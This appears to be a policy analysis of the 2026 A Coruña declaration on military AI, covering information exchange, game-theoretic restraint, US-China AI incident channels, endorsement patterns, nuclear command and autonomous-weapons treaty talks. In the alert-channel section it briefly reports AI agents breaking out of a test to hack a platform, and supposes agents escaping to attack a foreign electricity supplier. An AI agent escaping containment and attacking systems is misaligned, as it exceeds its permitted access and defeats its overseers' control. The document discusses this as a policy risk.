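| Policies and directives | Usually | They describe rules and intentions, with few technical details |
| Legal-review procedures | Usually | The questions reveal little about any one system |
| Points of contact | Yes | They are useless if nobody knows them |
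| Number of reviews, and how many ended in refusal | Perhaps | The figures may embarrass the ministry but seldom help an enemy |
| Performance data and failure rates | No | They show an enemy when and how to deceive the system |
| Targeting rules and confidence thresholds | No | An enemy could disguise its forces to fall just outside them |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The drone software in the earlier examples mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles far more often at dusk than by day. An enemy who knew this could send out tractors at dusk to make the artillery waste shells. A ministry might still give the error rates to an ally that plans to use the same software. The states do not distinguish between allies and rivals in paragraph 23, although the difference affects nearly every decision about what to release.

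Governments can also use the exception to avoid embarrassment. A government that has never carried out a legal review could refuse to describe its procedure on security grounds, and other states would have no way to challenge the refusal. Britain's publication of JSP 936 weakens that excuse. A ministry that considers its equivalent too sensitive to publish should at least be able to explain why.

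### Shared terms and capacity-building

Information is of little use if the recipient misunderstands it. In paragraph 22, the states call for "shared understandings regarding AI functions or capabilities across military applications". Suppose one of the two neighbours announces that it has no autonomous drones on the border, meaning that none of its drones there can fire without approval. The other takes "autonomous" to mean that a drone steers itself, sees drones doing that, and concludes that the announcement was a lie.

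The neighbours could avoid this by describing functions instead of labelling the whole machine. A drone might navigate by itself, detect vehicles and rank them as targets, but leave the decision to fire to an officer. States can agree on that description without first agreeing on whether the drone is lawful, or even how to define autonomy. But paragraph 22 does not assign the work to anyone.

Paragraph 24 covers capacity-building through regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, directories of contacts, exchanges of best practices and technology cooperation. Capacity-building matters for paragraph 23 because a ministry with few lawyers and no engineers can make little use of another state's risk-assessment method. The states recognise "existing asymmetries" but promise no money to reduce them. A directory of contacts would be cheap, though it would need regular updates as officials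 change jobs.

Technology cooperation is more delicate because an engineer who learns to test target-recognition software also learns a good deal about building it. According to Afina, participants in UNIDIR's 2025 consultations repeatedly worried that AI-enabled capabilities would spread to armed groups. They also thought capacity-building had to be accompanied by trust-building, and wanted "structured, neutral and independent channels" for the latter. A training course run by a supplier's own government would hardly qualify as neutral, since it might also be used to promote the supplier's products.

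### Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the summit that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". The Reuters report, as carried by Dawn, described them as caught between adopting responsible restrictions and not wanting to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma in the strict game-theory sense, exchanging information about policies will achieve very little.

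Suppose states A and B each choose between restraint, such as a rule that a person must approve every strike, and unrestrained use of military AI. Each state scores the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In each cell, A's score comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrained | B unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A unrestrained** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

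If B is restrained, A scores 3 with restraint and 4 without. If B is unrestrained, A scores 1 with restraint and 2 without. A therefore does better without restraint whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with 2 each, although both would have scored 3 if both had been restrained. Even if B gave A a complete and honest account of its policy, A would still do better without restraint.

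An *assurance game* differs in one respect. Each state now likes mutual restraint best and an advantage over a restrained rival second best.

| Assurance game | B restrained | B unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrained** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A unrestrained** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B is restrained. If the scores measure how much each outcome is worth, A can expect:

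- 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from restraint
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from unrestrained use

Restraint is better for A if *p* is greater than 1/2, so information that raises A's estimate of *p* from 40% to 60% changes its decision. If being the only restrained state were worth 0 instead of 1, *p* would have to be greater than 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for unrestrained use, so unrestrained use is better by 1 whatever A believes.

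Military AI involves both prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games, but some of the declaration's requests fit neither. Basic testing benefits an army whatever its rival does, because it helps keep targeting software from firing on the army's own tanks. A rule that slows down every shot is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the side that waits for approval may lose the battle. The border drone example is closer to an assurance game. Neither neighbour wants a war over a lost drone, and each would gladly keep its software from firing on strays if it trusted the other to do the same.

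Brekelmans does not seem to have meant "prisoner's dilemma" strictly. In a strict one, a rival's speed is no reason for restraint, but he added that the speed of Russia and China "increases the urgency to keep working on its responsible use".

States also face these choices year after year. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals may continue to show restraint if each expects the other to retaliate for a breach and cares enough about the future. But they have to be able to detect a breach, which is hard with software.

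### Stated policies that nobody can check

In the assurance game, A gains by announcing restraint even if it plans to be unrestrained, because an unrestrained A scores 3 when B is restrained and only 2 when B is not. B knows this, so it has reason to doubt the announcement. The game theorist Robert Aumann made the general point in 1990.

Suppose state A thinks there is a 40% chance that state B is restrained, and B then announces a policy of restraint. B would certainly make this announcement if it were restrained, but it would also make it 90% of the time if it were not. A's estimate should therefore rise only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), or 43%, which is not enough to change its choice.

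Now suppose that B also publishes its approval procedure, sends the officers who use it to a joint exercise and lets A's officers question them about difficult cases. If an unrestrained B could do all this convincingly only 30% of the time, A's estimate should rise to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or 69%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why items (a) and (b) of paragraph 23 together provide stronger evidence than a bare statement of policy. The national-security exception can weaken that evidence, because the details that are hardest to fake tend to be the ones ministries most want to protect.

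A recent understanding between the United States and China is a bare statement of this kind. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report on the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first standard covers far more than the second, but an officer who approved an AI's decision after two seconds would arguably satisfy both. Satellites could not detect whether anyone had approved it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

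### Exchanges since February 2026

No government appears to have cited paragraph 23 when publishing a legal-review method or opening a facility to visitors since the summit. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because armed forces often keep their staff talks private. Most public exchanges have taken place around the United Nations, including at the informal meeting on military AI in June.

UNIDIR set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France helped fund it. The centre resembles the regional ones in paragraph 24, but it is global, and nothing suggests that the declaration prompted it. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, also announced a forum on military AI in October but was vague about what it would do. It is encouraging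 that the United States and China helped fund the centre after declining to endorse the declaration, although funding research is much easier than telling a rival how one's own systems are tested.

### The US-China alert channel

These two governments have also gone further on crisis communication than paragraph 23 calls for. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and then announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) notes that the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, mentioned talks on AI but gave no specifics. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

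Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The military work is closer to item (d). The alert channel is meant for AI incidents in general, and economic officials have led the talks about it. According to a commentary from Fudan University, which cites Reuters, trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination on AI because they already met often. This is a sensible way to keep a channel in use, but a trade official may not know whom to contact at a naval headquarters in an emergency.

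Details have emerged slowly. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reported that in early October Bessent was still describing the notification process as a proposal and assuming that Beijing would agree. By 10 November he was saying that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

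Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok quote, argues that such a mechanism does not require the two sides to trust each other first, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. He wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents. In game-theory terms, he treats accidents as an assurance game. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the mechanism is easy to achieve but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively.

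In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Another American company's agents could plausibly attack a Chinese electricity supplier in the same way. The Chinese government would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. A prompt alert could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so states would have to work out how to make such alerts credible.

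Washington would be more convincing if it also sent the technical details that Chinese engineers need to shut the agents out, since a real attacker would want to keep those secret. But the same details might expose weaknesses in American systems, so officials would have to weigh national security against speed during the attack.

They would also have to hear about the incident in time. Lim and Kok point out that private companies have no role in the proposal, although a company is likely to be the first to know that its agents have escaped. If it spends two days investigating before it tells the US government, the warning will reach the Chinese government at least two days late.

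## Which states endorsed the declaration and why others did not

By July 2026, 45 states had endorsed the declaration, just over two-thirds of them in Europe or on its edge. The United States and China both declined to endorse it in February, though they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither is known to have given an official reason for declining, so their motives can only be inferred from their votes and statements on related texts.

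### Four counts

The published totals differ mainly because governments kept joining after the summit closed. The summit's announcement on 5 February gave 34 endorsing states, while Reuters reported 35 the same day. One government may have joined between the two counts. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and the list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's website had 45 states by early July. No list with more states is known to have appeared since.

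Five states joined in the three weeks after Reuters' count, and five more over the next four months. Late additions are unsurprising because officials in some governments need clearance at several levels to endorse anything. "35 of 85" is therefore a poor summary of the declaration's support, since it covers only the governments that were ready to endorse it on the day.

### Who is on the list

| Region | Endorsing states |
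|---|---|
| Europe and its edge (31) | Albania, Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia-Pacific (6) | Australia, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
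| Africa (4) | Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
| Americas (4) | Canada, Chile, Ecuador, Panama |

All six governments that organised the 2025 regional consultations endorsed the declaration, including Kenya and Pakistan. The consultations otherwise drew few endorsements from outside Europe. One of the five consultations covered West Asia and the Middle East, but Morocco is the only Arab state that endorsed the declaration. Three Latin American states endorsed it, but Brazil and Mexico did not.

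The endorsing states include 22 of the 27 members of the European Union, all but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. They also include 24 of NATO's 32 members. The eight that did not endorse are those same five countries, Montenegro, North Macedonia and the United States. Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea also endorsed the declaration, so at least 28 of the 45 endorsing states are treaty allies of the United States, which declined to endorse it.

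The United States, China and Russia, the world's three largest military spenders, did not endorse the declaration. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan did. Pakistan endorsed it even though its rival India did not, which suggests that Pakistan's generals did not think the declaration would put them at a disadvantage.

Of the endorsing states, Ukraine would lose the most from a real restriction on military AI, because it uses AI-guided drones against a larger enemy. The declaration does not ban or limit any weapon, so Ukraine had little reason to fear it. Ukraine also depends on other endorsing states for arms and money, and may have endorsed the declaration more for diplomatic reasons than for its content. The endorsement shows that a government fighting for survival can accept the declaration, but is not evidence that it has changed how Ukraine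 fights.

### Fewer endorsements than in The Hague and Seoul

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57 to just over 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by July |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No |

The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its count of 61 endorsements two days after the Seoul summit ended, so the closest equivalent for A Coruña is Reuters' count of 35, a fall of 43%. The fall is 26% if later endorsements are included.

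The number of endorsements for the Hague summit is less certain. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 states, while Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives more than 60 countries. Late endorsements may explain part of the difference. Some counts may also include territories, since the official list, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), covers both countries and territories.

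The A Coruña declaration is, as RSIS says, the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China endorsed. Both agreed to the 2023 Call to Action in The Hague, as did every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, according to Just Security. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, written for Reuters, also says that China endorsed in 2023 and declined in 2024. Reuters' report from A Coruña, as carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, wrongly says that around 60 nations, "excluding China but including the United States", endorsed a blueprint at the two earlier summits. That is true only of Seoul, and other outlets may have repeated the mistake.

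### The United States

The United States used to be one of REAIM's main supporters. At the Hague summit it launched its own Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding text with ten measures. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined by November 2023. The newspaper named ten American partners among them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and all ten have since endorsed the A Coruña text. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* adds that participants held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025.

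The United States also changed how it voted at the United Nations. In 2024 it voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that in November 2025 the United States voted against the two sponsors' next resolution, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The full Assembly later adopted it as resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The resolution is mild. It encourages states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and it provided for three days of informal talks in 2026.

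American diplomats objected on grounds of sovereignty. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) describes efforts to control AI "through the UN or other global bodies" as counterproductive. The country's *Explanation of vote* argues that resolution 80/58 could be a first step towards centralised control over American forces, and that letting the UN decide how AI develops would grossly infringe the sovereignty of states. But the diplomats welcomed engagement with other nations on military AI "outside the UN".

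This argument applies poorly to the declaration, because REAIM is outside the UN, has no authority over any army and produces texts that are not legally binding. A government that objected only to UN control could have endorsed all three REAIM documents. The phrase "other global bodies" might cover a series of summits, but Just Security observed in July 2026 that Washington had not rejected REAIM in the way it had rejected a UN role.

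The administration's wider dislike of international norms better explains the US refusal. Four weeks before the summit, the Department of War released a strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. In it, officials call for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism", and the only limit they set on military AI is that its use must be lawful. The administration's National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. Just Security infers from these documents that the administration has no interest in building norms or in helping others apply principles of responsible AI.

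The inference is well supported but slightly too broad. According to the US treasury secretary, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in November that humans should be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Trump thus accepted a principle close to one that his government had declined to endorse alongside its allies, but he did so with a single rival and without a published text. The administration may object mainly to the multilateral format.

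### China

China has moved away from REAIM without rejecting its principles. According to Just Security, its main objection in Seoul was to the wording on nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5 of REAIM's Blueprint, the states called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on using such weapons. The A Coruña declaration has no equivalent paragraph, but China still declined to endorse it, so it either had other objections in Seoul or has developed new ones since.

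Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces the Chinese foreign ministry's account of remarks at the A Coruña summit by Li Chijiang, the head of China's delegation. Li urged states to comply with IHL, keep weapon systems under human control at all times, and give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage". The demand for human control of weapons goes further than any operative paragraph of the declaration. Li also called for the UN to play its due role and for governance based on broad consensus. The ministry's account does not explain why China did not endorse the declaration.

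On the available evidence, China most likely did not endorse the declaration because it prefers to work through the UN. It voted for General Assembly resolution 80/58, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) calls on all parties to seek consensus on military AI through dialogue and cooperation. This explanation is weakened by the fact that China was already recommending the UN in February 2023, when it endorsed the Call to Action. But the General Assembly had no resolution on military AI then. Now that it does, China can show its support for responsible use there, where it has more influence over the text.

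Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper Beijing Daily, gave other reasons, according to a summary by Geopolitechs. Jin argued that the term "responsible use" is vague, that the framework does nothing to offset the advantages of states that moved first, and that it could entrench Western technological dominance. China is catching up quickly and, in Jin's view, needs room to develop its own systems. Jin also suggested that both superpowers saw little value in signing a text that would not bind states in practice.

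These are a journalist's views, and some of them conflict. A text too vague and weak to be worth signing is unlikely to hold back Chinese engineers. Jin's complaint about early movers is more coherent, because paragraph 24, on capacity-building, contains no promise of money. Jin's claim that Washington prefers exclusive rules among its allies is outdated, because the Trump administration stopped work on the Political Declaration, which came close to that.

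Just Security's July analysis points to military interest instead. China publicly favours a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but according to the analysis it will probably be cautious about anything that would soon limit its own advantages. This caution would matter more for a treaty than for the declaration, which requires so little that China could have endorsed it while giving up almost no military advantage.

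### Russia, India and other absent states

The organisers did not invite Russia to A Coruña because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the UN talks in June 2026, Russian diplomats called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Many of the endorsing states are European, which gives the second charge some support. But Russia also opposed the sponsors' resolution at the UN, which won 167 votes, so an invitation would probably not have changed its position. Russian diplomats say they could accept talks that include all the big powers and work by consensus, which would allow Russia to block any result.

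India voted for resolution 80/58 but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India (2025) explained that it regards international humanitarian law as the law governing armed conflict and does not accept that human rights law creates obligations during conflict, including in the use of AI. Paragraph 8 of the declaration covers human rights law, which may have discouraged India from endorsing it. But India has not publicly given this as a reason, and the word "applicable" in paragraph 8 would have allowed it to endorse the text without changing its view.

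Israel, which voted against the resolution, has made no known comment on the declaration. Poland and the three Baltic states have given no known explanation for their absence. All four border Russia, which might make them want to avoid limits on new weapons, but Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the declaration.

Some absent governments may have wanted a stronger text. In October 2025, Mexico introduced a UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, a subject the A Coruña text does not cover. It is unknown whether this omission influenced Mexico's decision not to endorse the declaration. Austria, which has sponsored UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, still endorsed it.

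### Why support fell

Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that a government unsure of its future relations with Washington may avoid a statement of principle that Washington might come to oppose. They also note that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to Spain than they had to South Korea, from which other governments would have inferred that the two cared little about the outcome.

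The delegates' accounts are direct evidence, although they are anonymous and name no country. The list of endorsing states suggests that European unease explains only part of the fall in support. Seven of America's 31 NATO allies have not endorsed. Even if all seven had supported the Seoul text, they and the United States would account for only half of the net loss of 16 states. Denmark endorsed despite the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom. Tension may have delayed more governments than it stopped, since ten joined after the summit.

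Afina, who advised on the process, instead told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This fits the reluctance of states without a national policy to endorse the earlier texts. A ministry that has never kept an audit trail can endorse "human-centric" AI more comfortably than paragraph 18. But the declaration is concrete only in the subjects it covers, and its wording leaves governments free to do very little. Cautious officials may still refuse a text that could lead to awkward questions at home.

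The summit's postponement from 2025, which RSIS partly blames, probably made matters worse without being a main cause. The delay pushed the summit into the weeks of the Greenland dispute, but American policy had changed earlier and would also have affected a summit in autumn 2025. Afina's explanation would have applied at any date.

Some observers think governments now prefer the UN to REAIM, since military AI has been on the General Assembly's agenda since 2024. RSIS calls this view misleading, because REAIM's co-chairs, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored the UN resolutions to bring the summits' ideas to more states. This is good evidence that the two processes were not designed as rivals, but other governments may still prefer the UN, whatever the sponsors intended. Many officials at the UNIDIR consultations said they would rather negotiate there.

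At least 122 states voted for resolution 80/58 without endorsing the declaration, which is consistent with such a preference. The timing also fits, because the Seoul summit took place just before the first UN resolution, when governments had fewer alternatives. But voting for three days of talks requires much less of a government than supporting legal reviews and audit trails, so the gap could instead reflect the discomfort that Afina described. Many of the 122 may also not have sent anyone to A Coruña.

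The change of administration best explains why the United States, which supported the Seoul text, did not endorse this one. The other states that supported the Seoul text but have not endorsed this one may have been influenced by tension with Washington, unease about concrete steps, a preference for the UN, or all three. Only statements from those governments could show which reasons mattered, and hardly any have made one.

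## What the declaration leaves out

Five months before the summit, the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body, gave governments five core recommendations in its report, "Responsible by Design". RSIS finds only two of them in the declaration.

Five commissioners presented the report to the summit's plenary session. HCSS, which runs the Commission's secretariat, treats the declaration's mention of the report as proof of a "direct contribution" to policy. In paragraph 4, the states take note of the report's recommendations and single out its emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance, oversight and accountability, but they do not mention its proposals on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum or an expert network.

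| Core recommendation | Closest passage in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Paragraphs 8 to 10 |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21, in weaker words |
| Conclude a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Establish a permanent dialogue mechanism | Paragraph 23(b), on dialogue between regions, and paragraph 28, on future REAIM hosts |
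| Develop a centralised expert network to spread knowledge | Paragraph 24, on regional centres, hubs and directories |

RSIS is probably too strict about the expert network. The regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and contact directories in paragraph 24 could do much of what the network would do. An official in Ghana who doubts a supplier's test results could use a directory to find an engineer in Singapore who has examined the same product. But the engineer would not have to reply, and nobody is responsible for noticing when two regional centres give conflicting advice. A central network with a small staff could deal with both problems.

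RSIS thinks governments are wary of new bodies because of the resources needed to sustain them. That is plausible, but leaving out the network probably won the declaration few endorsements, since a voluntary text would not have forced anyone to join or pay for it. UNIDIR has since filled part of the gap. Just Security reports that UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence, which opened on 17 June 2026, is a permanent platform for research, dialogue and capacity-building. The centre can also preserve knowledge that REAIM tends to lose because each summit has a new host.

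### Nuclear weapons

The declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. REAIM's Seoul Blueprint calls, in paragraph 5, for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This covers the launch itself and whatever leads a president to believe that an attack has begun, such as a satellite warning or an intelligence summary. The declaration also leaves out the danger, addressed in the same paragraph, that AI could help states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

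The main argument for such a clause is the risk of an accident. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Mexico and other states are concerned that technical faults in AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. A similar fault occurred without AI on 26 September 1983, when Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

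Even a much better system would need someone like Petrov. Such a system might never miss an attack and give a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. But if the chance of a real attack on any day were 1 in a million, false alarms would still outnumber real ones 100 to 1. These figures are invented, but real attacks are so rare that almost any plausible figures lead to the same conclusion.

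Requiring a person to order any nuclear launch would not be enough, because that person relies on warnings that AI may help produce. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in October that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear domain, according to ABC News. He said that AI is spreading into early warning and reconnaissance, and that it is hard to tell at which point people lose control. The word "informing" in the Seoul text covers this problem, but it is also the harder part to accept because it extends to equipment that armed forces are now modernising.

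Nuclear-armed states have shown little support for a general rule. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems". The United Nations lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

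RSIS says this is because such states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They may have other reasons. A government may want its enemies to believe that it would retaliate even if its leaders were dead. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Verification is also difficult, since no state is likely to let a rival inspect its launch software. Calls for human control often come with calls for disarmament, as in resolution 80/23 and the Blueprint.

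These objections apply more strongly to the binding agreement the Commission wanted than to a sentence in a voluntary text. Four nuclear-armed states have accepted such sentences elsewhere. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States used almost the same words as the Blueprint in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul text, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement covered only the decision, not the actions that inform it, so China might have accepted a shorter clause in A Coruña.

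If the organisers left out nuclear weapons to secure agreement, they gained little support by doing so. China still did not endorse the text, and 45 states have endorsed it, compared with 61 for the Seoul text, which included a nuclear clause. The comparison is imperfect because the American government had changed in the meantime, and the total might have been even lower with the clause. Britain and France, which had just voted against resolution 80/23, might also have objected to a new demand, but repeating the Seoul wording would probably not have driven them away, because they had already used it. Pakistan's likely reaction is harder to guess.

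### The case for and against a treaty on autonomous weapons

In paragraph 3 of the declaration, the states note the "ongoing work" of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. They do not propose a ban, a limit or negotiations. In Seoul they had named five military uses of AI that might deserve particular attention: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The A Coruña text has paragraphs on decision-support systems (12) and on legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons (16), but none on the other three.

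The ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want a binding treaty. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning both autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which forces may use them.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too general. For example, a drone might search 200 square kilometres for twelve hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. IHL requires the commander to take feasible precautions, but it sets no specific limits on the search's area or duration. One country's lawyers might approve the mission while another's reject it. A treaty could settle at least the clearest cases.

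They also want to act before the weapons become common. There is a precedent for this. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the expert group meets, banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, because few armies needed such lasers, while many want drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to their operator. According to activists cited in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), forces have already used drones capable of striking independently in some conflicts, though not on a large scale.

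The American and Russian positions partly overlap. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous technology and cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests.

Russia is right that the law of armed conflict already applies, but that does not make it sufficient. It also applied to chemical weapons and landmines before states concluded treaties on them. A better argument against the ICRC's approach is that fixed limits don't suit all circumstances, since an hour's search over a city may be more dangerous than a week's over open sea. Treaty drafters could address this by setting different limits for different surroundings. Cheating would also be easy to hide, because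 an army could make a supervised drone autonomous with a software update. Nobody has a good answer to that problem, but it affects voluntary norms just as much.

The American preference for voluntary norms would be more convincing if Washington had been keener to strengthen them. It declined to endorse the A Coruña text, and its diplomats have reportedly tried to weaken the expert group's draft. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats revised the draft intensively in the last 15 hours of the group's September session and deleted a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. A weapon that fails this standard would endanger its own side, so they may have objected less to reliability than to making it an international requirement.

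### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November after overnight talks. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

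The parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They left its legal form open. Once the group has drafted the text, it will recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the UN agreement a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, the Associated Press reports. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, and Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

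The new mandate is an advance on the group's previous task, which was only to prepare elements of an instrument. Its weakness is that it leaves the hardest question, whether the text will be binding, until last. A government that opposes a treaty can help write a strong text for two years and then agree to it only as a non-binding framework. It can also weaken the text during the negotiations, in case other governments later want to make it binding.

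Supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They might have enough support. Stop Killer Robots reports that 163 states supported the latest General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and that a similar resolution in 2025 received 156 votes in favour, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. But a treaty written elsewhere would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined it, and members can leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty.

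The Netherlands started the REAIM summits partly to widen a debate that had concentrated on autonomous weapons, so it made sense to leave treaty talks to the CCW. That is a better defence of the organisers' silence on this subject than the need for agreement. But they could still have added a sentence supporting negotiations, or advised commanders to limit the area and duration of an autonomous attack.

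Such a sentence might have led Ukraine and other states that are developing these weapons to refuse to endorse the declaration. Yet the present wording has not satisfied all seven states that proposed treaty negotiations either. Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama have endorsed the declaration, but Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand have not. REAIM's organisers also had more freedom than Thöni, because a government that dislikes a REAIM text can stay away but cannot stop others from endorsing it.

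### A permanent forum

The Seoul Blueprint commits states in paragraph 20 to continuing global and regional dialogue on military AI. The A Coruña declaration contains no such commitment. It mentions future REAIM hosts in paragraph 28, but as of February 2026 no government had offered to host another summit.

The search for a permanent forum has since moved to the United Nations. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* how AI spread across the agendas of many intergovernmental bodies in 2025. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the informal exchanges in June 2026 were meant to discuss the secretary-general's report on military AI, proposals for norms and the next steps. The office then had to prepare a factual summary for the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament.

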